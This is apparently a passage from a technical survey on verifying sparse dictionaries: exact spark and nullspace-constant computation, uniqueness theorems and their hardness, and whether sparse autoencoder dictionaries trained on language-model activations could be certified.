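The vector x is a kernel vector, and y_j indicates whether x may use column j. If y_j = 0, the second condition forces x_j = 0. If y_j = 1 and z_j = 0, x_j can be anything between −1 and 1. The one column with z_j = 1 must have x_j = 1, which excludes the zero vector. No dependency is lost, because we can rescale any nonzero kernel vector so that its entry of largest magnitude is 1. For the four-column dictionary from the first section, the solution is x = (−0.6, −0.8, 0, 1) with y = (1, 1, 0, 1), and the minimum is 3.

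Solvers begin by letting y and z take fractional values, which leaves a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the spark. This bound is never above 2, because setting x = 0, every y_j to 2/p and every z_j to 1/p satisfies all the conditions. That makes it useless here, since any dictionary without parallel columns has a spark of at least 3.

The solver then branches, splitting the problem into cases. Suppose it first chooses which z_j equals 1. In each case, the linear program minimizes the sum of absolute values over kernel vectors with x_j = 1 and no entry larger than 1. The smallest of these p sums is 1/α₁, where α₁ is the nullspace constant for k = 1. For the 16 × 32 dictionary built from a Hadamard matrix, this gives a lower bound of 5, the same as the coherence bound, while the spark is 8. Closing the gap requires further branching on the y_j or additional constraints.

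### Cutting planes from bases

Tillmann added constraints from matroid theory. If D has rank n, a basis is a set of n independent columns. A basis contains no dependent set, so every dependent set has at least one column outside the basis. For each basis, the y_j of the columns outside it must therefore sum to at least 1.

The four-column dictionary has three bases, each leaving out one column. The resulting constraints, y₁ ≥ 1, y₂ ≥ 1 and y₄ ≥ 1, prove without branching that the spark is at least 3.

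A large dictionary has too many bases to list, so the solver adds only constraints that its current fractional solution violates. To find one, it goes through the columns in decreasing order of y_j and keeps each column that is independent of those already kept. This gives the basis with the largest total y_j, so the columns outside it have the smallest possible total. If that total is below 1, the solver adds the constraint for this basis. Otherwise, the current solution satisfies the constraint for every basis. Combining these constraints with branching is called branch-and-cut.

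These constraints help least with dictionaries typical of random data. If D has full spark, every set of n columns is a basis, and setting every y_j to 1/(p − n) satisfies all the constraints. The y_j then sum to p/(p − n), which is only 2 for a dictionary with twice as many columns as rows. A full-spark 512 × 1024 dictionary has spark 513, and a solver would have to prove this almost entirely by branching.

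Tillmann's solver also uses lower bounds from compressed sensing and searches for small dependent sets, mostly by l1-minimisation. It stops exploring a case once the columns chosen so far are dependent, since adding more columns cannot give a smaller dependent set.

The journal that published the work, Computational Optimization and Applications, summarises the tests in *COAP 2019 Best Paper Prize*. They covered 100 matrices, the largest with well over 1000 columns, and allowed one hour for each. Two commercial solvers, Cplex and Gurobi, were run on the integer program above without the special constraints.

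| Solver | Matrices solved within an hour |
|---|---|
| Tillmann's | 82 |
| Cplex | 66 |
| Gurobi | 58 |

The specialised solver was also faster on average. Solving a separate sparsest-code problem for each column, as in the reduction by Tillmann and Pfetsch, was slower than solving the single integer program.

The 82 per cent success rate is encouraging, but it is an average over a particular collection of matrices, so an arbitrary dictionary with 1000 columns doesn't necessarily have an 82 per cent chance of being solved in an hour. A large matrix can be easy if it has a small dependent set of columns, because once the solver finds that set, it only has to rule out smaller ones.

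In 2020, Puchert and Tillmann adapted the method to compute the minimum distance of binary codes. According to a paper in *Computational Optimization and Applications*, an extension to finding the sparsest representation of a given data vector was also under way.

### What a solver that runs out of time has proved

A solver that stops early still gives an upper and a lower bound on the spark. The upper bound is the size of the smallest dependent set it has found, and the lower bound is the smallest bound among its unfinished cases. On the 18 matrices that no solver finished, the gap between these bounds averaged about 200 per cent for Tillmann's solver and 300 per cent for the others. Because these gaps exceed 100 per cent, they must be relative to the lower bound, so a gap of 200 per cent means that the upper bound is three times the lower one.

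Suppose the solver has found 30 dependent columns and proved that the spark is at least 10. All 4-sparse codes are then unique, and some 15-sparse codes are not. Sparsity levels from 5 to 14 remain undecided. A verifier who only needs uniqueness for 4-sparse codes can stop here without computing the exact spark.

The upper bound is easier to check than the lower bound, because the 30 columns are a short certificate for it. The proof of the lower bound consists of every case the solver examined, with a dual vector for each to show that the linear program's minimum is as high as claimed. Each case is easy to check, but there may be millions of them. A long proof is expected for a coNP-complete problem, and in practice most users trust the solver without checking it.

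### Sensor networks and block structure

Engineers who design sensor networks had earlier developed exact algorithms for computing a quantity called cogirth. Each sensor in a linear network measures a combination of unknown quantities and can be represented as a column of a matrix. The network can no longer determine all the quantities once removing the failed sensors' columns lowers the matrix's rank. The cogirth is the smallest number of columns whose removal does this, and it equals the number of nonzero entries in the sparsest nonzero combination of the matrix's rows. Gaussian elimination gives a matrix whose rows span the kernel of D, and the cogirth of that matrix is the spark of D, so a program that computes cogirth can also compute spark.

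Cho and colleagues rearrange the rows and columns of a matrix with many zeros so that the nonzero entries fall into separate blocks, apart from a few border columns that several blocks share. Once the algorithm has ruled out very small sets of columns, it only needs to examine each block together with the border.

The first example is a 12 × 34 matrix with a cogirth of 7, made up of four blocks of eight columns and two border columns. Testing sets of columns from the whole matrix took 7,055,731 rank computations and 204 seconds, while the block method took 4,243 computations and 0.11 seconds. For a 27 × 63 matrix with nine blocks and a cogirth of 8, the block method cut the time from 148 hours to 7.8 hours.

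The savings depend on the matrix's block structure. With too many border columns, the method is the same as exhaustive testing, and a matrix with few zeros usually has no useful blocks.

### Exact nullspace constants

The nullspace constant α_k determines whether l1-minimisation recovers every k-sparse code. For a fixed set of k columns, solving one linear program per sign pattern gives the largest share of a kernel vector's l1 norm that those columns can hold. Opposite patterns give the same answer, so five columns require 16 programs. α_k is the largest such share over all sets of k columns, and it is hard to compute because there are so many sets.

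Cho and Xu (2013), in *Precisely Verifying the Null Space Conditions in Compressed Sensing*, avoid checking most large sets of columns by computing bounds from smaller sets. Each bound limits the share of a null-space vector's ℓ1 norm that a set of columns can hold. A set of five columns contains ten triples, and each column belongs to six of them, so the five columns' maximum share is at most one sixth of the sum of the ten triples' maximum shares.

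Their "sandwiching" algorithm computes the exact share for every triple, uses these shares to compute an upper bound for every set of five, and sorts the sets from largest bound to smallest. It then computes exact shares in that order. Once the next bound is no larger than the largest exact share found so far, no remaining set can exceed that share, so it equals α₅.

The table gives results for one random Gaussian kernel of each size. Cho and Xu estimated that checking all 658,008 sets of five columns would take about 16 days for each matrix.

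| Size n × p | α₅ | Sets of five computed exactly | Minutes | Largest k with α_k < ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 40 | 0.71 | 3,897 | 134 | 2 |
| 24 × 40 | 0.63 | 148 | 92 | 3 |
| 28 × 40 | 0.52 | 78 | 92 | 4 |
| 32 × 40 | 0.50 | 702 | 8 | 4 |

For the middle two sizes, the linear and semidefinite relaxations had certified only k = 2 and k = 3. The comparison is slightly inexact because the relaxations were tested in earlier experiments on other random matrices.

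The triples took about 86 of the 92 minutes. The last row is faster because the algorithm started from pairs. A dictionary with 1000 columns has 166 million triples, which would take nearly three years at the same speed, even if the larger linear programs took no longer to solve. Better software and many processors would shorten this a great deal, but the algorithm would also have to sort about 8 × 10¹² sets of five.

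A later tree-search version avoids that list. It builds sets one column at a time. At each step, it adds the exact share of the columns chosen so far to the largest single-column shares still available, which gives an upper bound on the share of any set that could result. If this bound is below the best share already found, the search abandons the branch. It can also stop once the upper bound on α_k drops below ½ or the lower bound reaches ½, since either settles whether l1-minimisation always works. The tree search has computed α₄ for a 320 × 400 matrix from a network-measurement problem, but for Gaussian matrices with 1000 columns or more, a day of computation produced only an upper bound on α₂.

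### Exact restricted isometry constants

Gally and Pfetsch (2016), in *Computing Restricted Isometry Constants via Mixed-Integer Semidefinite Programming*, added binary variables to the semidefinite relaxation of restricted isometry. As before, a matrix X stands for the products x_i x_j. Each binary variable z_j indicates whether column j of the dictionary is used. At most s of the z_j can equal 1, and z_j = 0 forces row and column j of X to be zero.

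The binary variables exclude the spread-out solutions that made the relaxation weak. Once they fix a set of s columns, the semidefinite program minimises the squared length over those columns alone. The minimum is the smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix, and a rank-one solution attains it. The program therefore gives the exact constant even without the rank condition.

Gally and Pfetsch tested 63 matrices with 30 to 40 columns and sparsity s between 3 and 5. Computing how much a matrix can shrink a sparse vector took about three and a half minutes on average, and computing how much it can stretch one took about two minutes. The method finished every computation within the four-hour limit except the shrinking computation for three matrices of rank one, where the underlying semidefinite solver broke down.

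The relaxation took about three seconds, but its bounds were loose compared with the exact values. Its lower bounds on how far a matrix shrinks sparse vectors were about 90 per cent too low, and its upper bounds on stretching were about 30 per cent too high. Every matrix had a restricted isometry constant of at least 0.85, well above the threshold of 0.414. Gally and Pfetsch attribute these high constants to the matrices' small size.

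At these sizes, though, enumeration is faster. With 30 columns and s = 5 there are only 142,506 sets to check, and an ordinary computer can find the eigenvalues of that many 5 × 5 matrices in seconds. Branch-and-bound could only be faster for larger s and p, which the tests don't cover.

### When a near-dependency counts as a dependency

All these programs use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every number to a fixed number of digits. A solver therefore treats an equation as satisfied if the error is below some tolerance, commonly 10⁻⁶, and treats a variable as an integer if its value is similarly close to an integer. These tolerances can change the spark that the solver reports.

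In a version of the earlier near-dependent example, the columns are the three coordinate vectors and (1, 1, 0.000001)/√2. The spark is 4, but in the linear dependence among these columns, when the fourth column has coefficient 1, the third has a coefficient of only about 0.0000007 in absolute value. The solver can set y₃ to that value, treat it as zero and report a spark of 3.

Mistakes of this kind are fairly harmless when certifying uniqueness, since they make the spark look too small. But rounding can also make the bound for one case slightly too high, so the solver may discard a case that contains the smallest dependent set and report too large a spark. Rounding can even stop an algorithm from finishing. Cho and colleagues found that a method for listing all minimal sets whose removal lowers the rank could enter an infinite loop, and it failed on both of their main examples.

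Exact arithmetic removes these errors, and using it to check a proposed solution takes little computation. Koch, Berthold and colleagues' collection of integer-programming test problems includes a checker that uses exact arithmetic to measure the accuracy of solutions. Such a check can confirm that a set of columns is dependent, but it does not confirm the lower bound, which depends on all the cases the solver discarded.

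Exact arithmetic can also give a wrong result when the matrix entries have been rounded. A computer has to round the entries of a Fourier matrix to store them. After rounding, the 200 columns of the Dirac comb are almost certainly no longer exactly dependent, so an exact solver would miss the most important dependency.

It is better to choose the tolerance deliberately. Instead of Dx = 0, the integer program can require every entry of Dx to lie between −τ and τ, for some τ well above the solver's own tolerance. The program is still linear apart from its binary variables. If its minimum is greater than 2k, then for every nonzero vector h with at most 2k nonzero entries, the largest absolute entry of Dh is greater than τ times the largest absolute entry of h.

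This guarantee covers noisy data. If two k-sparse codes both reproduce every entry of b to within η, each of their coefficients differs by less than 2η/τ. With τ = 0.01 and η = 0.0001, that difference is less than 0.02. The exact spark is n + 1 for almost every dictionary, but this minimum can be smaller, so computing it can reveal weaknesses that the exact spark does not show.

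## What more must be verified when the dictionary is learned from data?

The certificates described so far apply to a given dictionary. To show that a dictionary D learned from data is canonical, a verifier must also show that no other n × p matrix gives every data vector a k-sparse code, except for copies of D with reordered or rescaled columns.

### A large spark is not enough

Let n = 4 and p = 5, where d₁ to d₄ are the coordinate vectors and d₅ = (½, ½, ½, ½). The only linear dependency uses all five columns, so the spark is 5 and every 2-sparse code is unique. Suppose d₂ appears in the data only with d₁. Then every data vector is either x₁d₁ + x₂d₂, with both coefficients positive, or a combination of at most two of the other columns.

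Now replace d₂ with g = (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Since d₂ = 0.75d₁ + 1.25g,

x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ = (x₁ + 0.75x₂)d₁ + 1.25x₂g.

Every data vector still has a code with the same number of nonzero entries, and the new dictionary also has spark 5. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two dictionaries, but a single data vector such as d₂ + d₃ would, because it has no 2-sparse code in the new dictionary.

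*Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) describes a more extreme case. If two columns always appear together, with independent Gaussian coefficients, rotating both within their plane does not change the distribution of the data.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a recovery theorem whose proof infers a unique dictionary directly from spark(D) > 2k, with no condition on which columns appear together. The five-column example shows that this inference can fail.

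### A uniqueness theorem and its hypotheses

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions that are sufficient. Let T be the number of ways to choose k of the p columns. Their proof shows that D is canonical if

- spark(D) > 2k;
- for every set of k columns, at least kT of the data vectors have codes on exactly those columns;
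- any k of the codes on the same set are linearly independent;
- D reproduces every data vector exactly.

The rival dictionary may be any n × p matrix that gives each data vector a k-sparse code. It does not have to satisfy the spark condition, which helps because a verifier could not check that condition for unknown rivals.

| What the theorem assumes | Can a verifier check it? |
|---|---|
| spark(D) > 2k | coNP-complete in general, but feasible relative to the amount of data required |
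| enough codes on every set of k columns | yes, by counting |
| any k codes on the same set are independent | a full-spark problem, though continuous random coefficients satisfy it with probability one |
| exact fit | yes, with one matrix multiplication |
| rivals have p columns and k-sparse codes | no check needed, since this is part of the claim |

The amount of data the theorem requires is a bigger obstacle than checking the spark. The theorem requires kT² data vectors, and there are fewer than T² sets of 2k columns, so a computer that could read all the data could also test every such set. For p = 1000 and k = 5, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten columns, but the theorem requires about 3.4 × 10²⁶ data vectors. No real data set is that large, and the theorem does not apply to smaller ones.

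Hillar and Sommer show that if D is fixed and the coefficients are random, k + 1 codes on each set of columns are enough with probability one, which still means about 5 × 10¹³ data vectors. They note that in computer experiments, learning succeeds with less data than their bounds require. Much better bounds exist when D has no more columns than dimensions. In *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, Cohen and Gillis (2018) prove that a number of data vectors proportional to p can suffice if a fixed share of the coefficients, such as 10 per cent, is zero.

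Without the limits on p and k, trivial alternative dictionaries would always exist. A dictionary with one column for each data vector gives every data vector a 1-sparse code, and any basis of the space gives every data vector an n-sparse code.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a theorem that also covers rival dictionaries with more or fewer columns than D. Under its assumptions, no rival can have sparser codes than D, and a rival with fewer columns must use at least 2k of them for some data vector. The theorem assumes that the rivals satisfy a lower restricted isometry bound and that the codes are "rich", meaning that the codes on each set of k columns do not fit into finitely many subspaces of dimension less than k. For k ≥ 2, no finite data set is rich, because its codes lie on finitely many lines. Richness is therefore an assumption about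 the source of the data, which a verifier cannot check from a finite sample.

### Fewer combinations, and some noise

Garfinkle and Hillar showed that the data do not have to contain every combination of k columns. A small example of theirs shows how the proof works. Let n = 5 and p = 6, with the five coordinate vectors as d₁ to d₅ and d₆ = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1)/√3. Columns 1, 3, 5 and 6 are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4. This fails the spark condition, and some 2-sparse codes are not unique.

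Suppose the columns are arranged in a circle and the data use only neighbouring pairs: d₁ and d₂, d₂ and d₃, and so on up to d₆ and d₁. Each pair spans a plane. If each plane contains 16 data vectors, no two of them parallel, there are 96 in total.

A rival with six columns has only 15 pairs, so at least two of the 16 vectors in each plane must have codes on the same pair, and that pair must span the plane. Each of the six planes is therefore spanned by two rival columns, which makes 12 in total if we count a column once for each plane it helps to span. But no nonzero vector lies in more than two of the planes, and only the multiples of d₁ to d₆ lie in two. So each of the six rival columns must help to span exactly two planes, which makes it a multiple of one of the original columns. No two of them can be multiples of the same column, because they would then have to span a plane together,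 which parallel columns cannot do. The rival is therefore D with its columns reordered and rescaled.

For general k, Garfinkle and Hillar arrange the columns in a circle and use only the p sets of k neighbouring columns. This reduces the number of combinations from T to p, but each combination still needs more than (k − 1)T data vectors. With p = 1000 and k = 5, the total is about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ vectors. The theorem still guarantees a partial match if the rival dictionary has a few extra columns. For example, with enough data, a rival with 1010 columns must contain at least 960 of the original 1000.

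Their theorem also allows for noise. If a rival dictionary reproduces each vector Dx to within ε, and ε is small enough, its columns match those of D to within Cε after reordering and rescaling. If the data are the coordinate vectors and k = 1, then C = 1 and ε must be below 1/√2, or about 0.71. When ε reaches that value, the single column (½, ½, 0, …, 0) can approximate both of the first two coordinate vectors, which leaves one of the rival's columns unused.

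In general, C depends on the angles between the subspaces spanned by different sets of columns. Garfinkle and Hillar give an explicit formula for C and conclude that their theorem provides a way to confirm uniqueness, but not an efficient one. For fixed k, the computation takes polynomial time.

### Finding the best dictionary is hard

When no dictionary fits the data exactly, a verifier might ask whether D fits better than any other dictionary of its size. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, proved that finding the dictionary with the smallest total squared error is NP-hard, even with two columns and k = 1. In that case, each data vector has to be close to a multiple of one of the two columns, so the task is to split the data into two groups. An eigenvalue computation finds the best column for each group once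 the split is known, so the difficulty lies in choosing the split.

The proof starts from a graph with v vertices and m edges, and gives each edge an arbitrary direction. Each vertex becomes a data vector with one entry for each edge: 1 if the edge leaves the vertex, −1 if it enters, and 0 otherwise. Every vector also has the same very large extra entry, which forces the coefficients to be almost equal, so the best column for a group is essentially the group's average.

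When we add up the vectors in a group, the two entries for an edge inside the group cancel, and only the edges between the groups remain. If the groups have a and b vertices and c edges run between them, the total squared error is therefore about

2m − vc/(ab).

The best dictionary gives the densest cut, the split that maximises c/(ab). For a square with four vertices and four edges, grouping opposite corners cuts all four edges and gives an error of 4. Separating one corner from the other three cuts two edges and gives an error of about 5.33. Finding the densest cut of a general graph is NP-hard.

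Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, studied exact fits instead, where the goal is to find a dictionary D that represents all the data with the fewest nonzero coefficients in total. He proved that this is NP-hard even if D is square and all the data entries are 0 or 1.

An algorithm that always found the square dictionary with the sparsest codes could compute the spark of any matrix. Let D be the dictionary, and let the columns of Y and X be the data and their codes, so that DX = Y. If the data span the whole space, D is invertible and X = D⁻¹Y, so the rows of X form a basis of the row space of Y. The best dictionary gives the basis with the fewest nonzero entries. That basis must include a sparsest nonzero vector of the space, since otherwise swapping one in would reduce the number of nonzero entries. If we choose Y so that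 its rows form a basis of the kernel of a matrix A, the sparsest row of X therefore has exactly spark(A) nonzero entries.

The smallest total is also hard to approximate. Tillmann shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can come within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) of it, for any fixed ε > 0, unless every problem in NP has a quasipolynomial-time algorithm.

These results also limit what a verifier can confirm about a dictionary someone else has found. If a fast test could confirm that no two-column dictionary fits better than a given one, then for the graph data, the densest cut would be a short proof that no denser cut exists, and NP would equal coNP.

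### How hard is it to decide whether a dictionary is unique?

Garfinkle and Hillar asked in 2016 how hard it is to decide whether a given dictionary is the only one, and there seems to be no published answer. The hardness of finding the best dictionary does not settle the question. The problem is easy for exact fits with k = 1, because the data then lie on lines through the origin and the dictionary is canonical exactly when there are p different lines.

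If sparsity means the total number of nonzero coefficients, as in Tillmann's problem, deciding uniqueness is coNP-hard. This can be proved by a reduction from the earlier exact cover problem, with 3k elements and a list of triples. The supplied dictionary has one row for each element and k additional rows. Its columns are

- one column for each triple, with ones in the rows of its three elements;
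- k unit vectors, one for each additional row;
- a column b with ones in all the element rows and zeros in the additional rows.

The data are k different multiples of each triple column and each unit vector, plus b and a vector w with ones in the additional rows and zeros elsewhere. In the supplied dictionary, w is the sum of the k unit vectors, and every other data vector is a multiple of one column. So b and w together need k + 1 nonzero coefficients.

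A rival dictionary that lacks one of the triple columns or unit vectors needs an extra coefficient for each of that column's k multiples, which makes the total too large. A rival of the same size can therefore differ only in its last column. If that column is w, then w needs one coefficient and b needs as many as its sparsest code in the triple columns. This number is k if an exact cover exists and larger otherwise.

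Any other last column is also too costly when there is no exact cover:

- If b does not use it, b needs at least k + 1 coefficients and w at least one.
- If b uses it but w does not, w needs k coefficients and b at least two.
- If both use it, unit vectors must cancel its entries in the additional rows for b and fill its empty ones for w, which takes at least k coefficients besides the two for the column itself.

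The supplied dictionary is therefore the only one with a total this small if and only if no exact cover exists. With the triples 123, 145, 246 and 356, replacing b with w raises the coefficient count for these two vectors from three to five. If we add the triple 456, the count is three with either dictionary, so the supplied one is no longer unique.

This proof does not apply when the limit is k nonzero coefficients per data vector, as in Hillar and Sommer's theorem. The complexity of that version appears to be open.

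### Algorithms that assume a random source

Some algorithms provably learn the true dictionary in polynomial time, because their guarantees cover only data from a suitable random source. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, assume that D has mutual coherence of at most about (log n)/√n. In the simplest version of their theorem, they also assume the following about the codes:

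- Nonzero coefficients average zero, have absolute values between 1 and a fixed constant, and are independent once their positions are known.
- Small groups of up to three columns do not appear together much more often than they would if they appeared independently.

The algorithm first computes the inner products of pairs of data vectors. If two data vectors share no column of D, low coherence makes their inner product small, very probably below ½ in absolute value. A larger inner product therefore indicates a shared column. This test misses some shared columns because their contributions cancel, so the algorithm combines the results for several vectors to build overlapping clusters, one for each column of D. The vectors in a cluster vary most in the direction of their shared column, which gives an estimate of that column that further steps refine.

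This works for k up to about √n, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as k is also below about p^(2/5). It requires on the order of (p²/k² + pk²) log p data vectors. For p = 1000 and k = 5, that is about 450,000 times an unspecified constant, while the theorem without a random model requires 3.4 × 10²⁶.

The algorithm of Barak and colleagues needs no limit on coherence and allows many more than √n nonzero coefficients. It averages a high even power of the inner product between the data and a unit vector u. Under their assumptions, this average is largest when u is close to a column of D, and sum-of-squares relaxations can find such vectors. With probability at least 0.9, the algorithm returns a set of vectors close to the true columns.

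In both cases, if the data come from the assumed model, the output is very probably right, and nobody has to compute a spark. But the algorithm does not certify that a particular data set came from that model. A verifier can check the fitted codes for some violations of the model. In the five-column example, the verifier could find by counting that d₂ never appears without d₁, which the model of Arora and colleagues does not allow in a large dictionary where each column is rare. Passing such checks would not exclude a rival whose codes follow some other pattern.

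Squires and Ravikumar treat this dependence on the model as a general feature of concept extraction. In one of their examples, the data take the values u and v equally often. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Another is that a concept with probability ¾ produces u two-thirds of the time and v otherwise, while a concept with probability ¼ always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data, so choosing between them requires an assumption about which models are allowed. The choice affects how to interpret an observation of v, which can come from only one concept under the first explanation but is equally likely to come from either under the second.

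### Refuting uniqueness with a second dictionary

If a different dictionary fits the data as well as D at the same size and sparsity, neither dictionary is canonical. Such a counterexample takes little computation to check. The verifier checks the fit with one matrix multiplication and the sparsity by counting nonzero coefficients. To confirm that the dictionaries differ, the verifier computes the inner products between their columns and looks for a column of one that is not parallel to any column of the other.

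Finding a rival may still be hard, and writing one down exactly might be difficult too. Tillmann did not know whether his problem is in NP, which would require a short certificate whenever a sufficiently sparse dictionary exists.

With noisy data, very small changes to the columns usually fit within the tolerance, so a useful refutation has to show a difference larger than the noise can explain. The average similarity between two dictionaries can be high despite such a difference. Wang, Quach and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the columns of two dictionaries so that the average inner product is as large as possible. For the two five-column dictionaries, four pairs match perfectly and the fifth, d₂ and g, has an inner product of 0.8. The average is 0.96, although d₂ and g are about 37 degrees apart.

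A verifier can sometimes find a flaw without a second dictionary. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives necessary conditions for a dictionary to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which must be non-negative. These conditions imply that no column of an optimal dictionary is active only when another column is.

The original five-column dictionary violates this condition. Replacing d₂ with h = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) gives

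x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ = (x₁ − 0.75x₂)d₁ + 1.25x₂h.

The coefficients now add up to x₁ + 0.5x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂, and they stay non-negative if x₁ is always at least 0.75x₂. The penalty is therefore lower with h than with d₂, even if d₂ generated the data. A dictionary that does not satisfy Dorrell's conditions is not optimal for this objective, but even if a dictionary satisfies them, a very different one may do equally well.

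## Could anyone verify the feature dictionary of a language model?

Interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a language model's activations, the vectors the network computes at a given layer as it reads text. Wang, Quach and colleagues trained one of modest size on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google. The SAE's dictionary has p = 4096 columns, and each code uses k = 80 of them. The activations at this layer have dimension n = 2304, according to *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features.

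Every 80-sparse code of this dictionary is unique if and only if its spark is above 160. The spark is very probably 2305, the largest possible value, since a dependency among fewer columns would be a coincidence. A verifier who wants proof has to show that every set of 160 of the 4096 columns is linearly independent.

### One dictionary put through the tests

To certify k = 80, the coherence bound needs μ below 1/159, or about 0.0063, so every pair of columns would have to be within 0.36 degrees of a right angle. This is impossible for 4096 vectors in 2304 dimensions, because the Welch bound puts their coherence at 0.0138 or more. Even at that minimum, the coherence bound could certify only up to k = 36.

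Wang and colleagues quote a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1, which guarantees only that the spark is greater than k, not 2k. For k = 80 it requires μ below 0.0127, which the Welch bound also rules out.

Trained dictionaries usually have coherence far above the minimum. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs with non-negative coefficients often learn pairs of nearly opposite columns. The inner product of such a pair is close to 1 in absolute value, so coherence can certify uniqueness only for 1-sparse codes.

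Linear programming has a higher limit, but it also falls short of 80. The test searches for a matrix Y such that the k largest absolute values in each column of I − YᵀD add up to less than ½. YᵀD has rank at most 2304, so the squares of the entries of I − YᵀD add up to at least 4096 − 2304 = 1792, an average of about 0.44 per column. The squares in a column that passes the test for k = 80 add up to less than ¼, so at least one column must fail. The same calculation shows that the test cannot certify k above 48 for any dictionary of this shape.

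Brute force would have to check about 10²⁹² sets of 160 columns. The average-case estimate for Gaussian matrices, p^(s²/n) steps, is much lower. With s = 160, the exponent is about 11, which gives roughly 10⁴⁰ steps before logarithmic factors. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps per second would still need about 300 trillion years. The omitted factors matter at this size, because the lazy algorithm would need sets of more than 160 columns and so would be no faster than brute force.

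A certificate of restricted isometry may not exist. In a Gaussian matrix of this shape, we can combine the 160 columns with the largest absolute entries in one row, weighting each column by its entry in that row. The squared length of the result is about 1.42 times that of the coefficient vector, so δ₁₆₀ is at least about 0.42. Choosing the columns more carefully raises this lower bound. In a typical random dictionary, δ₁₆₀ therefore exceeds the 0.414 threshold for k = 80, and no amount of computing time would let a verifier certify otherwise.

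The next table gives the coherence and brute-force calculations for other SAEs. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) also used Gemma-2 2B. Nelson and colleagues used Pythia-160M, a smaller research model, and Song and colleagues used both models.

| SAE | Size n × p | k | Largest k that coherence could certify at this size | Sets of 2k columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
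| Wang and colleagues, Gemma | 2304 × 4096 | 80 | 36 | 10²⁹² |
| Song and colleagues, Gemma | 2304 × 65,536 | 80 | 24 | 10⁴⁸⁶ |
| Miller and colleagues, Gemma | 2304 × 65,536 | 20 | 24 | 10¹⁴⁵ |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia | 768 × 16,384 | 20 | 14 | 10¹²¹ |
| Nelson and colleagues, Pythia | 768 × 4096 | 40 | 15 | 10¹⁷⁰ |

Only the SAE with k = 20 on Gemma is within the limit set by the Welch bound. Even at this size, a dictionary with low enough coherence may not exist, because the Welch bound is only a lower bound on coherence and may be unattainable.

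### A round trip from codes to activations and back

Song and colleagues propose a way to establish the spark condition without examining sets of columns. An SAE's encoder E turns a data vector into a k-sparse code, and its dictionary D turns the code back into a data vector. They prove that if E(Df) = f for every k-sparse code f, then spark(D) > 2k. If the spark were 2k or less, two different k-sparse codes would give the same data vector, and the encoder could return only one of them.

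The proof is correct, but the round trip has to work for every k-sparse code, so testing a sample of codes shows very little. Suppose exactly one set of 160 columns in the Gemma dictionary were dependent and all smaller sets were independent. An 80-sparse code could be ambiguous only if it used 80 of those 160 columns. If a verifier chose 80 columns at random, the probability that they all came from this set would be about 10⁻¹²³.

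Testing every code is no easier than the original problem. If the spark is above 2k, an encoder that searches all sets of k columns always returns the right code. An encoder that can pass the full test exists exactly when spark(D) > 2k, and deciding whether this holds is coNP-complete.

Song and colleagues derive the round trip from two conditions on the training data. The SAE must reconstruct every data vector exactly, and every k-sparse code must be the code of some data vector. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the second condition on a finite data set. In fact, no finite data set satisfies it, because there are infinitely many k-sparse codes.

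Wang and colleagues omit this second condition when they summarise the result, and without it the conclusion is false. For example, if no data vector uses columns 7 and 8, those columns could be identical. The spark would then be 2, but the SAE could still reconstruct all the data perfectly.

The usual kind of encoder cannot pass the full test when p > n and k ≥ 2. It multiplies the data vector by a p × n matrix W, adds a constant to each entry, and keeps the k largest entries. If a code has coefficient a on column d_i and b on column d_j, a correct round trip returns a for column i, whatever the value of b. Row i of W must therefore have inner product 1 with d_i and 0 with d_j. Since this applies to every pair of columns, WD would have to be the p × p identity matrix, which is impossible because WD has rank at most n.

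In the proof by Song and colleagues, the encoder uses the dictionary's columns as the rows of W. The round trip would then require all the columns to be mutually orthogonal, but at most n vectors in n dimensions can be mutually orthogonal. So the theorem is true, but it does not apply to any SAE of this kind with more columns than dimensions.

Encoders that take several steps can avoid this problem. Nelson and colleagues use one that corrects its code repeatedly, five times in their experiments. On synthetic data made from a known dictionary of random columns, it reduced the squared reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001, and different training runs found almost exactly the same codes. This is good evidence that the encoder works on typical codes, but it doesn't show that the encoder works on every code.

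### The fit is not exact

Classical uniqueness theorems assume that the dictionary reproduces the data exactly, but SAEs trained on language models only approximate the data. Nelson and colleagues scaled Pythia's activations to unit length and trained a standard SAE on them, which left a mean squared error of 0.166. The typical error vector is therefore about 0.41 times as long as the data vector. Their most accurate design reduced the mean squared error only to 0.148.

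The noise bound from restricted isometry is weak at this level of error. For data vectors of length 1, it allows two codes that fit the same vector this closely to be 0.82 apart, even in the ideal case δ_2k = 0, so two codes could fit the same activation equally well and have little in common.

The theorems also require far more data than exist. For p = 4096 and k = 80, Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires about 3 × 10³⁴¹ data vectors. Song and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words), each of which gives one data vector. Algorithms that assume a random model of the data need much less, but the verifier then has to justify that assumption.

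### How far do training runs agree?

If researchers cannot obtain a certificate, they can still train an SAE several times and compare the dictionaries. Song and colleagues did this, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They matched the columns of each pair of dictionaries and measured agreement by the average absolute inner product of the matched columns.

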